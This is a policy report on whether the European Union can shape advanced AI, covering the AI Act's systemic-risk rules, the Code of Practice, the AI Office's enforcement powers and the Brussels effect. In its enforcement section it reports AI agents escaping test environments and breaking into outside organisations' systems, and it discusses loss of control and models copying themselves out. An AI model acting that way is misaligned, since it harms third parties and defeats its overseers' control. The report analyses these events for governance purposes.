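# Does the European Union Matter for the Long-Run Outcomes of Advanced AI?

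## What the question means and where the EU stands in AI

The European Union (EU) is a political and economic union of 27 countries with about 450 million inhabitants. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, is the world's most comprehensive binding law on artificial intelligence. But companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable AI models. People who study AI governance (the laws, institutions and norms that shape how companies and states build and use AI) therefore disagree about whether the EU can change how advanced AI turns out.

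The disagreement is mainly about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. One form it could take is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general models at a given time and the few companies that train them. Those companies need huge amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The stakes are highest where AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The European Commission shares at least part of this worry. Its *Scope and objectives*, a public guide to the AI Act, lists biological attacks and escape from human control among the dangers of the most advanced models.

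### What it would take for the EU to matter

In this report, the EU matters if different EU actions would change how transformative AI is developed or governed. This test is stricter than asking whether companies obey EU law. Suppose an EU rule requires a developer to check whether its new model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer would have run the same check anyway under its own safety policy, the rule has changed very little. But if the check happens only because of the rule, and the result keeps a dangerous model off the market, the EU has mattered a good deal. Nobody can observe the world without the rule, so most claims about EU influence rest on indirect evidence about what companies and governments would otherwise have done.

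EU influence can also do harm. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* (Nicolas, 2022) lists arguments on both sides, including the worry that EU safety rules would slow American developers more than Chinese ones, because American companies earn more of their revenue in Europe. This argument implies that the EU does have influence, and that its influence makes things worse if it is better for the United States to reach AGI before China.

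Whether a person should work on EU policy is another separate question. Nicolas published the list on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The list's original title asked whether the EU was relevant for AGI governance. A commenter objected that much of the list did not address that question. For instance, a job in the EU institutions might let someone improve animal welfare, which may be a good reason to take the job but is not evidence about the trajectory of AI. Nicolas agreed and changed the title.

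More recent writing also mixes the question of whether the EU matters with the question of where an extra person would be useful. *More EAs should consider working for the EU* (2026), by current and former Commission staff, estimates that only about two dozen people from the movement work in the EU institutions, against some 32,000 staff in the Commission alone. This is an argument about the second question. The post also reports that fairly junior officials can shape which evaluations frontier AI companies have to run, which bears on whether the EU matters, provided the evaluations lead companies to do something they would not otherwise have done.

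### Who decides what

"Brussels" is shorthand for several institutions. The European Union's *Set-up and location* describes how they divide the work. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and checks that countries apply them. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, adopt laws jointly. The heads of state or government meet as the European Council to set the general political direction, but do not pass ordinary laws. Member states then carry out most of what these institutions agree.

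The EU may act only where the treaties between its members give it authority. The European Commission distinguishes areas where only the EU can legislate, areas where it shares that power with national governments, and areas where it can merely support them. For AI, the division looks roughly like this:

| Area | Who decides | What it covers in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competition rules, customs | The EU alone | Mergers and market power of AI companies |
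| Single market | The EU and member states; countries may legislate where the EU has not | The AI Act |
| Industry, education | Member states, with EU support | National AI programmes, training of engineers |
| National security, defence | Member states | Military AI, intelligence agencies |
| Exports of goods with civilian and military uses | The EU sets a common list; member states decide most licences | Chip-making machines |

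The bottom two rows matter most for existential risk because they cover the cases where governments treat AI as a source of power. SIEPS (2025), a Swedish institute for European policy studies, explains that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The AI Act's *Recital 24* cites that article as a reason for excluding military and defence uses of AI from the law. The EU's most important AI law therefore does not apply to military uses of AI by European armies, or by American or Chinese ones.

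The EU and its member states share authority over export controls, meaning bans and licence requirements on sending technology abroad. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) covers 2024 trade in "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A common EU list determines which goods need authorisation, and national authorities decide who gets it, apart from some standing EU-wide permissions. Exporters had authorisation for €77.6 billion of dual-use trade that year, and member states reported 487 refusals worth €0.2 billion. Equipment for making and testing semiconductors made up 9% of the value under individual and general authorisations. This category includes machines made by the Dutch company ASML, the EU's strongest industrial asset, and the Dutch government licenses their export.

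Even inside the single market, the EU depends on its members to act on time. The AI Act gave them until August 2025 to name the national authorities that supervise AI systems. In November 2026, six countries had still not chosen one and ten more had made only provisional decisions, according to *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会* (陈, 2026), a Chinese article relaying Politico's reporting. The Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models on which frontier companies' products run, so the delay is less relevant to frontier AI than it seems.

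The United Kingdom has left the EU and takes no part in its decisions. Since January 2021 it has also been a destination for which European Commission export rules require authorisation. Older writing about "Europe" often counts British assets, especially the AI laboratory DeepMind in London, as if the EU controlled them.

### Who builds frontier AI at the end of 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot follow some months behind. The gap between the two countries has at times been small. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model was ahead by only 2.7% in March 2026. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, according to The Next Web (2026), which cites the same annual survey.

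The EU has one developer that is regularly mentioned alongside these, the French company Mistral. When Mistral released Mistral Large 4, *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) ranked France third in the world for the power of its AI models. That ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are, and 陈 describes Mistral's models as clearly behind the best Chinese open ones. Europe also had far less private AI investment in 2025, at $21 billion compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Private investment is an unreliable measure of capability, since China's figure in The Next Web is only $12.4 billion, but Europe has no comparable record of building strong models with less money. An EU envoy quoted in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) gave that estimate of the time Europe has left.

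The EU is mostly an outsider that wants to influence what others build. Participants in the early debate assumed this.

### How the debate began

Until about 2019, people concerned with existential risk from AI had looked almost entirely at the United States and China. In *How Europe might matter for AI governance*, Stefan Torges (2019) of the Effective Altruism Foundation asked how European governments could influence AI, though he acknowledged that his knowledge of European institutions was superficial. He wrote that Europe could directly regulate DeepMind, which was located there, and companies such as Google and Facebook, which did business there. It could also have indirect influence, because its laws might serve as a model elsewhere and its countries have a large say in international bodies. Europe might also tip the balance between the United States and China, for instance by joining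 or refusing to join sanctions, or by blocking Chinese takeovers of AI companies.

Torges thought direct influence was the more important kind, and he most wanted someone to investigate the legal position of DeepMind. Since Brexit, DeepMind is no longer based in an EU member state, so the EU has lost the direct influence he had in mind. The EU can still regulate DeepMind's models when Google offers them on the EU market, because the AI Act also covers providers outside the EU, but it has the same power over any American company that does this. Torges was also less enthusiastic about European governance work than the title of his post suggests. He thought the best case for it was probably personal fit, since a French or German citizen cannot easily take a job in the US government, and he found the more general reasons fairly weak.

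Both he and later writers leaned on the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without any international agreement. It has two forms:

- In the **de facto Brussels effect**, companies follow EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it, usually because one version of a product is cheaper than two.
- In the **de jure Brussels effect**, other governments adopt laws modelled on EU law.

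The standard example of both is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Torges noted that China and California appeared to have modelled their own privacy rules on it.

Michael Aird (2022), in *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, distinguished the EU's influence abroad from its influence through developers inside the EU. He gave four mechanisms for influence abroad: the Brussels effect, copying for other reasons, shifts in what people regard as normal policy, and the use of the EU as a testing ground. Copying may need no market pressure. A busy official with little expertise may borrow an EU text because it already exists and because somebody else will take the blame if it goes wrong. As a testing ground, the EU can be useful even when it passes a bad law, if other governments learn from the failure. A reviewer of Aird's post added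 that a lack of EU policy also has effects abroad, because governments with good proposals may then find no ally influential enough to help them.

Influence through developers in the EU depends on one of three things happening: a European company takes the lead, one comes close enough behind to affect how the leaders behave, or the world ends up with between three and ten important developers, which could plausibly include a European one. Aird agreed with the common view that influence abroad deserves most of the attention, but said he had not seen a careful analysis of the less ambitious possibilities. He also thought the EU was probably getting enough attention already.

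### The case on each side

The case for EU relevance that Nicolas assembled in 2022 starts with the size of the EU market and the Brussels effect. The EU was then writing its AI law, and legal definitions of words like "robustness" tend to last, so early choices could shape industry practice for decades. The EU also belongs to many of the bodies where countries negotiate about technology. Its politics may be more favourable to safety than American or Chinese politics, partly because its treaties contain the precautionary principle, which favours caution when evidence of harm is incomplete, and partly because a region that is behind has less to lose from slowing the leaders down. Finally, if safety-minded people inside AI companies have limited power over their employers, someone outside has to set limits, and the EU is one of the few bodies that can do so by law.

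The case against the EU mattering starts with the fact that it does not build the technology. Companies or governments racing for AGI might give up European customers rather than accept a delay, and military projects would be beyond the EU's reach anyway. EU law is also slow, so on very short timelines AGI would arrive before new legislation had time to work. The EU might even weaken or break apart. Policy work could also backfire. Talking to politicians about AGI could persuade them to race for it, and a partisan fight over AI safety could corrupt the research, as happened with tobacco and climate change.

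Two objections in the comments on Nicolas's post seem stronger than most of what was in the list. One commenter argued that the EU looks important under the liberal theory of international relations, which stresses institutions and cooperation, but much less so under the realist theory, which stresses rivalry between states that distrust each other. The commenter expected dangerous AGI development to look realist, and also doubted that the EU could act quickly and decisively enough in a crisis. Nicolas largely conceded the second point for emergencies that leave three to six months to respond, because a US president can issue executive orders and the EU has no equivalent. Over longer periods he thought the EU had the advantage, because the US Congress was deadlocked while the EU kept passing technology laws. For the short emergencies, he hoped that a regulator with experience of auditing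 AI would already be in place. The AI Office, which did not exist when he wrote, is a young and partial version of such a regulator.

Much of this material is dated. *More EAs should consider working for the EU* itself warns that the forum posts on the subject are several years old, and the AI Act, once a draft, is now in force. Later writers worry more about the EU's capacity. In *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI*, Chiara draws on her work at Talos, a group that trains people for European AI policy. She argues that the EU needs enough expertise, infrastructure and capital of its own before it can play a meaningful role, and asks whether the Brussels effect is out of date. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published in June 2026, made a similar case by depicting an EU that slides into irrelevance because it had not invested in compute. Caudron replied in *Why Europe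 must step out of this AI race* that Europe should leave the race for the most powerful models and concentrate on putting useful ones to work. That might well be good for the European economy, but the EU's influence over existential risk would then depend almost entirely on what it can demand from developers elsewhere or deny them.

Taken together, these writings point to five routes by which the EU could change the outcome:

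1. **Binding rules.** The EU can require developers to assess and reduce risks as a condition of selling in its market.
2. **Company behaviour worldwide.** Developers may apply the same safeguards to everyone, through the de facto Brussels effect.
3. **Other governments.** Foreign lawmakers may copy EU law or learn from it, and European diplomats may help to bring about international agreements.
4. **Chip-making machines.** European governments can allow or refuse exports that other countries need to make advanced chips.
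5. **European frontier AI.** A developer inside the EU could become important enough to affect how the leading companies behave, or to give the EU a seat in negotiations between them.

The routes can fail separately or together. If a company complied in Europe and nowhere else, the second route would fail but the first would still work. The routes could fail together if the United States uses Europe's dependence on American technology to make the EU back down, or if transformative AI arrives before slower institutions can respond.

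## What the EU can demand of frontier AI developers

Binding rules are the EU's most direct route to influence, because they do not depend on foreign governments copying Europe or on companies choosing to treat all their customers alike. Most of the AI Act has little to do with frontier AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk based on how an AI system is used, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with minimal risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The strictest rules in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk" and are the ones relevant to catastrophes.

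### Which models count

Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of part of the law, includes the legal definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Harm to society as a whole plainly includes human extinction, though the definition doesn't mention it.

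Capability is hard to measure in advance, so the Act uses compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, meaning individual additions or multiplications. Outsiders can estimate the number with a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the model. Two models trained on 15 trillion tokens can fall on either side of the line:

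- With 100 billion parameters, training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold.
- With 200 billion parameters, it takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above it.

The developer of the smaller model would cross the threshold by using 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. It might also cross it through compute that the formula leaves out, since the Act's recitals (its explanatory notes) count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion for each token would need about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations for 15 trillion tokens, so it could be very capable and still fall well below the threshold.

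Crossing the compute threshold therefore only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, based on factors such as its benchmark results or number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. The leading American companies' best models clearly qualify because they exceed the threshold by a wide margin. The doubtful cases are efficient models from smaller developers, including some that anyone can download.

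### What developers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- Test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it cause harm.
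- Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model as well as from selling or using it.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible fixes.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

These duties are so general that a developer could run a few weak tests, judge the remaining risk to be small and say it had complied. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, spells out how to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and most of the leading American developers have done so, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission by other means that it fulfils the duties.

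Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will judge risks and which levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; attacks on computer systems; and large-scale manipulation of people. It tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and compares the risk with the levels set in its framework. If the risk is too high, the signatory must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. It sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally before release, with the results and its reasons for going ahead. In many cases, independent evaluators must also test the model.

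The Code also makes two of the vaguer duties more specific. It turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first incident report. For example, a company has five days after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if critical infrastructure has suffered serious and irreversible disruption. The Code also requires security measures to guard against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

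The main weakness is that each company decides what risk is acceptable. The AI Office can dispute the company's reasoning, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit, such as a maximum probability of catastrophe. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine in Europe, but an AI developer can send in its report and release its model without waiting for approval, unless the Commission steps in.

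Several signatories had their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, with capability thresholds and tests for some of the same dangers, so part of the Code formalizes existing practice. But a developer under pressure from competitors can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, whereas it risks a fine if it drops the tests that Article 55 requires. This suggests that the duties matter less today, while the leading companies do much of this anyway, than they would if competition were closer.

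### What the Commission can do about it

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. On that date Brussels became "the world's top AI regulator", according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a transitional period remains for models that were on the market before August 2025. Their providers have until August 2027 to comply, but frontier developers replace their models so quickly that the exception will soon cover few important models.

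The Commission now has these powers:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | To check compliance, or when the scientific panel needs information | Requests since August |
| Evaluate a model and demand access (Article 92) | When information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
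| Request risk mitigation (Article 93) | When an evaluation has raised serious concern | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | None, but a public warning in September |
| Order interim measures | When serious damage threatens and a breach seems likely | None |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | After a breach of the rules, or a refusal to cooperate | None |

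An information request has to state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The provider must answer, and Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusal is an offence in itself, so the Commission can punish a company for refusing without first proving that its model is dangerous.

If a developer's answers are not good enough, the AI Office can examine the model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act also lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk even if nobody suspects a breach, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameter values), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every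 level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do.

The Commission's power to order changes has odd gaps. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but that clause omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after it has carried out an evaluation that produces a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model. Read literally, it would let the Commission take a model off the market on weaker evidence than it needs to request a safeguard, though a court would probably object.

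The most likely outcome in practice is a negotiated settlement. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments, and the Commission can then make these binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Such a settlement could improve safety without a fine or a public fight, but it could also let a company off with vague assurances. Christoph expects developers to draw conclusions from the first few cases.

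In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including a ban on placing a model on the market, before it opens formal proceedings. But the Commission needs grounds to believe that the provider has broken the law. If a developer followed every procedure and still produced a dangerous model, the Commission would have to rely on an evaluation, which takes time, or on its untested power to restrict a model under Article 93.

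Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, and Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The 3% rate is lower than the 4% under the GDPR and the 6% under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A fine of $1.5 billion would hurt, but companies that spend tens of billions a year on data centres could decide to pay it if they thought a few months' lead was worth more.

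Losing the European market is the bigger threat, but a recall removes the model only from the EU and leaves it on sale everywhere else. That works for harms that happen where people use the product. It does little against an engineered pandemic, which would reach Europe even if the person who started it had used the model in Texas. Against existential risks, the power to recall is therefore useful mainly for pushing a developer to fix a model for everyone.

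Slow enforcement is also a problem. The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the company can challenge a decision in court. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of gaining its powers under the Act in 2023, and he thinks this early action made other platforms take the law more seriously. But it did not fine X until December 2025, two years after opening the case, and frontier AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

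### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed to the news site Euractiv that same week that the Commission had just used its new powers for the first time (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 26 August).

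The Commission sent two sets of requests, which partly explains why accounts of who received them differ. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. A smaller group, which Virkkunen described only as some developers of "the most advanced" models, also had to answer questions about safety. The Commission asked them how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some providers had not received the safety request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

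OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those exceptions. In September the Commission would not say whether either had received a formal request. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both had voluntarily handed over documents, and the AI Office sent formal requests after finding them insufficient. The two companies probably received these requests after the August round, but the Commission has not publicly confirmed this.

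The investigation concerns incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) acted against outside organisations. In July, OpenAI models left the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. It later emerged that in May, thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over a European website and others had attacked RubyGems, a service for software developers.

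The incidents were an early test of the reporting duty, with mixed results. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, which was a reportable incident under the Act according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). It also filed a report about the website, as the Commission confirmed in *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026). But a Commission spokesperson would not say when that report arrived, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known of the website incident for weeks before the company acknowledged it publicly. If OpenAI took as long to file the report, it may have missed the Code's deadline.

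OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems attack when the Commission answered questions in September for Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with OpenAI, but outside researchers had made the attack public. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

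The Commission made its toughest public statement on 11 September, the day the researchers published their findings. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a journalist's question at a daily briefing, and there is no sign that the Commission was preparing a recall. Cornelißen thinks one is unlikely, though no longer unthinkable.

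The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting of the Commission's scientific advisers on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, how well humans can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. These topics are central to the debate about existential risk, and an official EU body now discusses them as part of its supervision of companies. The panel can also issue alerts that lead to an evaluation, although it has not publicly done so.

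By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no compulsory evaluation, order or fine. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but those tests are poor evidence of what the new powers can achieve, because Anthropic at least had offered it access to an earlier model. The strongest evidence is the October request, because without its powers the AI Office could not have insisted on more than OpenAI and Anthropic chose to hand over in the summer. A change in how the two companies test or contain their models would show that the EU had mattered here, but it is not publicly known whether the request has led to one.

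Four months is also a short time in which to judge a regulator. Given how long the case against X took, the absence of fines is weak evidence of how the AI Office will enforce the rules. The absence of a compulsory evaluation is somewhat stronger evidence, because the summer's incidents gave the Office about as clear a reason to order one as it is likely to get, short of a disaster, and it chose to ask questions first.

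### Too few people

The AI Office's small staff may be one reason for caution. In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had a technical background (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. By either count, a few dozen people have to supervise every frontier developer that sells in Europe, and some of these companies employ thousands.

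The AI Office started with a budget of about €46 million, while the British government put an initial £100 million into what became its AI Security Institute. The British institute studies and tests models with the developers' cooperation and cannot compel anyone to give it access, whereas the AI Office can demand a model's weights. But this power is of little use unless the AI Office has people who can study them. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) considers it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. On that view, the AI Office might have enough staff only just in time, or too late.

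The Commission can draw on outside experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 members, and the AI Office can appoint some of them directly to evaluate a model. But the panel's members are mostly academics with other jobs, and Christoph thinks that few people anywhere are qualified to assess frontier models. The independence requirement shrinks the pool further. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months, and many of the best evaluators work with the companies they would examine.

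### What the AI Office doesn't hear about

The AI Office mostly learns about a model from the company that made it. The developer estimates its training compute, writes the Model Report and decides whether an incident was serious. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, Yicai reported. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, so the complaint seems too strong, but the RubyGems attack supports the underlying worry. In December 2025, Negele and colleagues had already listed Europe's limited awareness of frontier AI progress among its main weaknesses. The information requests may slowly improve that awareness. The Commission has also set up channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, which give it sources inside companies.

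The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so developers may have no duty to report near misses. For example, a model might try to escape from its test environment and fail, or escape and do nothing harmful. Anyone worried about losing control of AI would want regulators to hear about this. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses because airlines and pilots have to report many of them.

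### Testing and internal use

The Act may not even cover the summer's incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption applies because the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. There are reasonable arguments that the Act does cover the incidents. Article 55 requires developers to address risks that stem from the "development" of a model, which would make little sense if development were entirely exempt. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, and the Code calls for some risk assessment before release. The exemption also doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, though the drafters presumably had planned trials in mind rather than agents escaping from tests.

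No court has ruled on whether the Act covers a model before it reaches the market. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate a frontier model once it is a product, but has little say during the months when the developer is learning what it can do. If the Commission's broader view holds, the EU can ask how a company contains a model that no customer has used yet. This may be the Act's most important legal question for loss of control, since a model could do serious damage before anyone decides to sell it.

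The EU's position is even weaker for models that a company never sells. Under the Act, a company makes a model available when it supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A developer in California that keeps its best model for its own research does not supply it to anyone in Europe. The recitals suggest that the duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and that do not affect people's rights. But they also say that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so they can be cited for either reading. Even if the Commission established that the duties apply, it would have trouble enforcing them. It can take a model off the European market, but an internal model isn't on that market, so the Commission would have to threaten the company's other products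 instead.

The AI Act's exclusion for military and national security uses covers only systems that serve those purposes exclusively, so a commercial model is still covered by the Act if its developer also sells it to an army. But the AI Office has no right to request information about a system that a developer builds solely for a defence ministry or an intelligence agency.

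## When EU rules change what companies do worldwide

Taking a model off the EU market does little to protect Europe from dangers that can come from anywhere, so EU rules reduce existential risk mainly if developers apply the same safeguards to all their users. EU law can't make them do that, but the de facto Brussels effect might.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Others had already observed that companies had to meet California's strict environmental standards to sell there, and that it often made sense to build all their products to those standards instead of running a second production line. Bradford argued that EU rules affect products worldwide in the same way, but only under certain conditions.

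### Bradford's five conditions

In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford sets out the conditions necessary for one government's rules to spread in this way. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

To change what companies do worldwide, a government needs a market so large that foreign companies can't afford to leave it, and the EU probably has one. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) puts the EU's share of the global AI market at 15% or more, based on three rough estimates: about 20% from AI spending, 22% from the EU's share of the software market, and 15% from its share of the world economy. But on any of these estimates, most of the market is outside the EU, and the larger that part is, the more a company can earn there from a separate version that ignores EU rules. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial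 Intelligence?*, adds that many governments now want national models trained on their own languages and cultures, so the AI market may become less uniform than the social media market was.

The government also needs the capacity to write detailed rules and enforce them. The EU partly meets this condition, because the AI Office has the legal powers to supervise frontier developers but only a few dozen people to do it. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that if enforcement is weak, companies can ignore the rules even inside the EU, and then there is no compliant product to spread to other countries.

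EU rules can change what a company does worldwide only if they are stricter than the rules elsewhere on at least one point. Otherwise a company that obeys the law at home already satisfies the EU. The United States has no comparable federal law, but California now has the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which also deals with catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there, so EU rules add something for them only where they go further than California's.

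The rules must also target something that can't easily move away. Bradford contrasts capital, which investors can shift to another country, with consumers, who mostly stay where they are. The AI Act fits this condition well because it applies to models offered in the EU wherever the developer trained them, so a company can't escape it by moving a data centre to Texas. But a company can release its products later in Europe than elsewhere, a possible reaction that Siegmann and Anderljung had already listed.

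Finally, the company must find it impractical to follow different rules in different places. Bradford calls this non-divisibility. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she said that this is the most important condition in her theory, and she described several forms of it. Two companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so the strictest competition authority can decide for everyone. Separating European users may be technically difficult, for instance when privacy protections are part of a product's basic design, or it may cost more than it saves. Some companies also don't want to signal to customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

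### What a company can split by region

A frontier developer normally trains a model once and serves the same weights to users in Paris and Texas. If the developer tests whether the model can help make a biological weapon, the result holds for both places. But the developer can still choose a different launch date for each country, switch features on or off according to where a user lives, and filter some users' requests more strictly than others'.

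Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for when a company has to change a fundamental part of a system early in its development. If EU law required a different training process, a company that wanted a laxer version for Americans would have to train and maintain two models. But if the law only requires a notice at the start of a chat, the company can easily show it to Europeans alone.

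Alex Engler made a similar distinction in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written while the Act was still a draft. He argued that a second production line for Europe is expensive for makers of physical products, but that code is much more flexible. Some software is still hard to split by region. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a worldwide network of users, so the company can't easily isolate the European part. But a firm that builds CV-screening models for individual employers can follow the EU's rules for European clients and skip the expensive parts, such as human oversight, for the rest. Engler didn't discuss frontier models separately, but by his criteria they seem expensive to duplicate for Europe during training and easier to adapt after release.

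For the kinds of work that the AI Act might lead a developer to do, this reasoning suggests the following:

| Task | Can the company do it only for Europe? | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No, if everyone gets the same model | Wide |
| Protecting weights from theft | No, because a copy stolen in America is the same model | Wide |
| Changing how it trains a model | Only by training a second one | Wide |
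| Filtering dangerous requests | Yes | Wide if cheap, otherwise narrow |
| Delaying or withholding a model | Yes | Narrow |

Models that anyone can download are an exception. Once people have the weights, the developer can't control which filters they use, and a release in one country soon reaches all the others. A lasting safeguard therefore has to be built into the model itself, so users everywhere get it.

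### Comply everywhere, split or leave

Siegmann and Anderljung describe the company's choice in two steps. It first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the EU-compliant version elsewhere too, which pays off when

profit elsewhere from the EU version > profit elsewhere from a laxer version − cost of keeping two versions

The one-off cost of meeting EU rules drops out of this comparison, because the company has to pay it for Europe either way.

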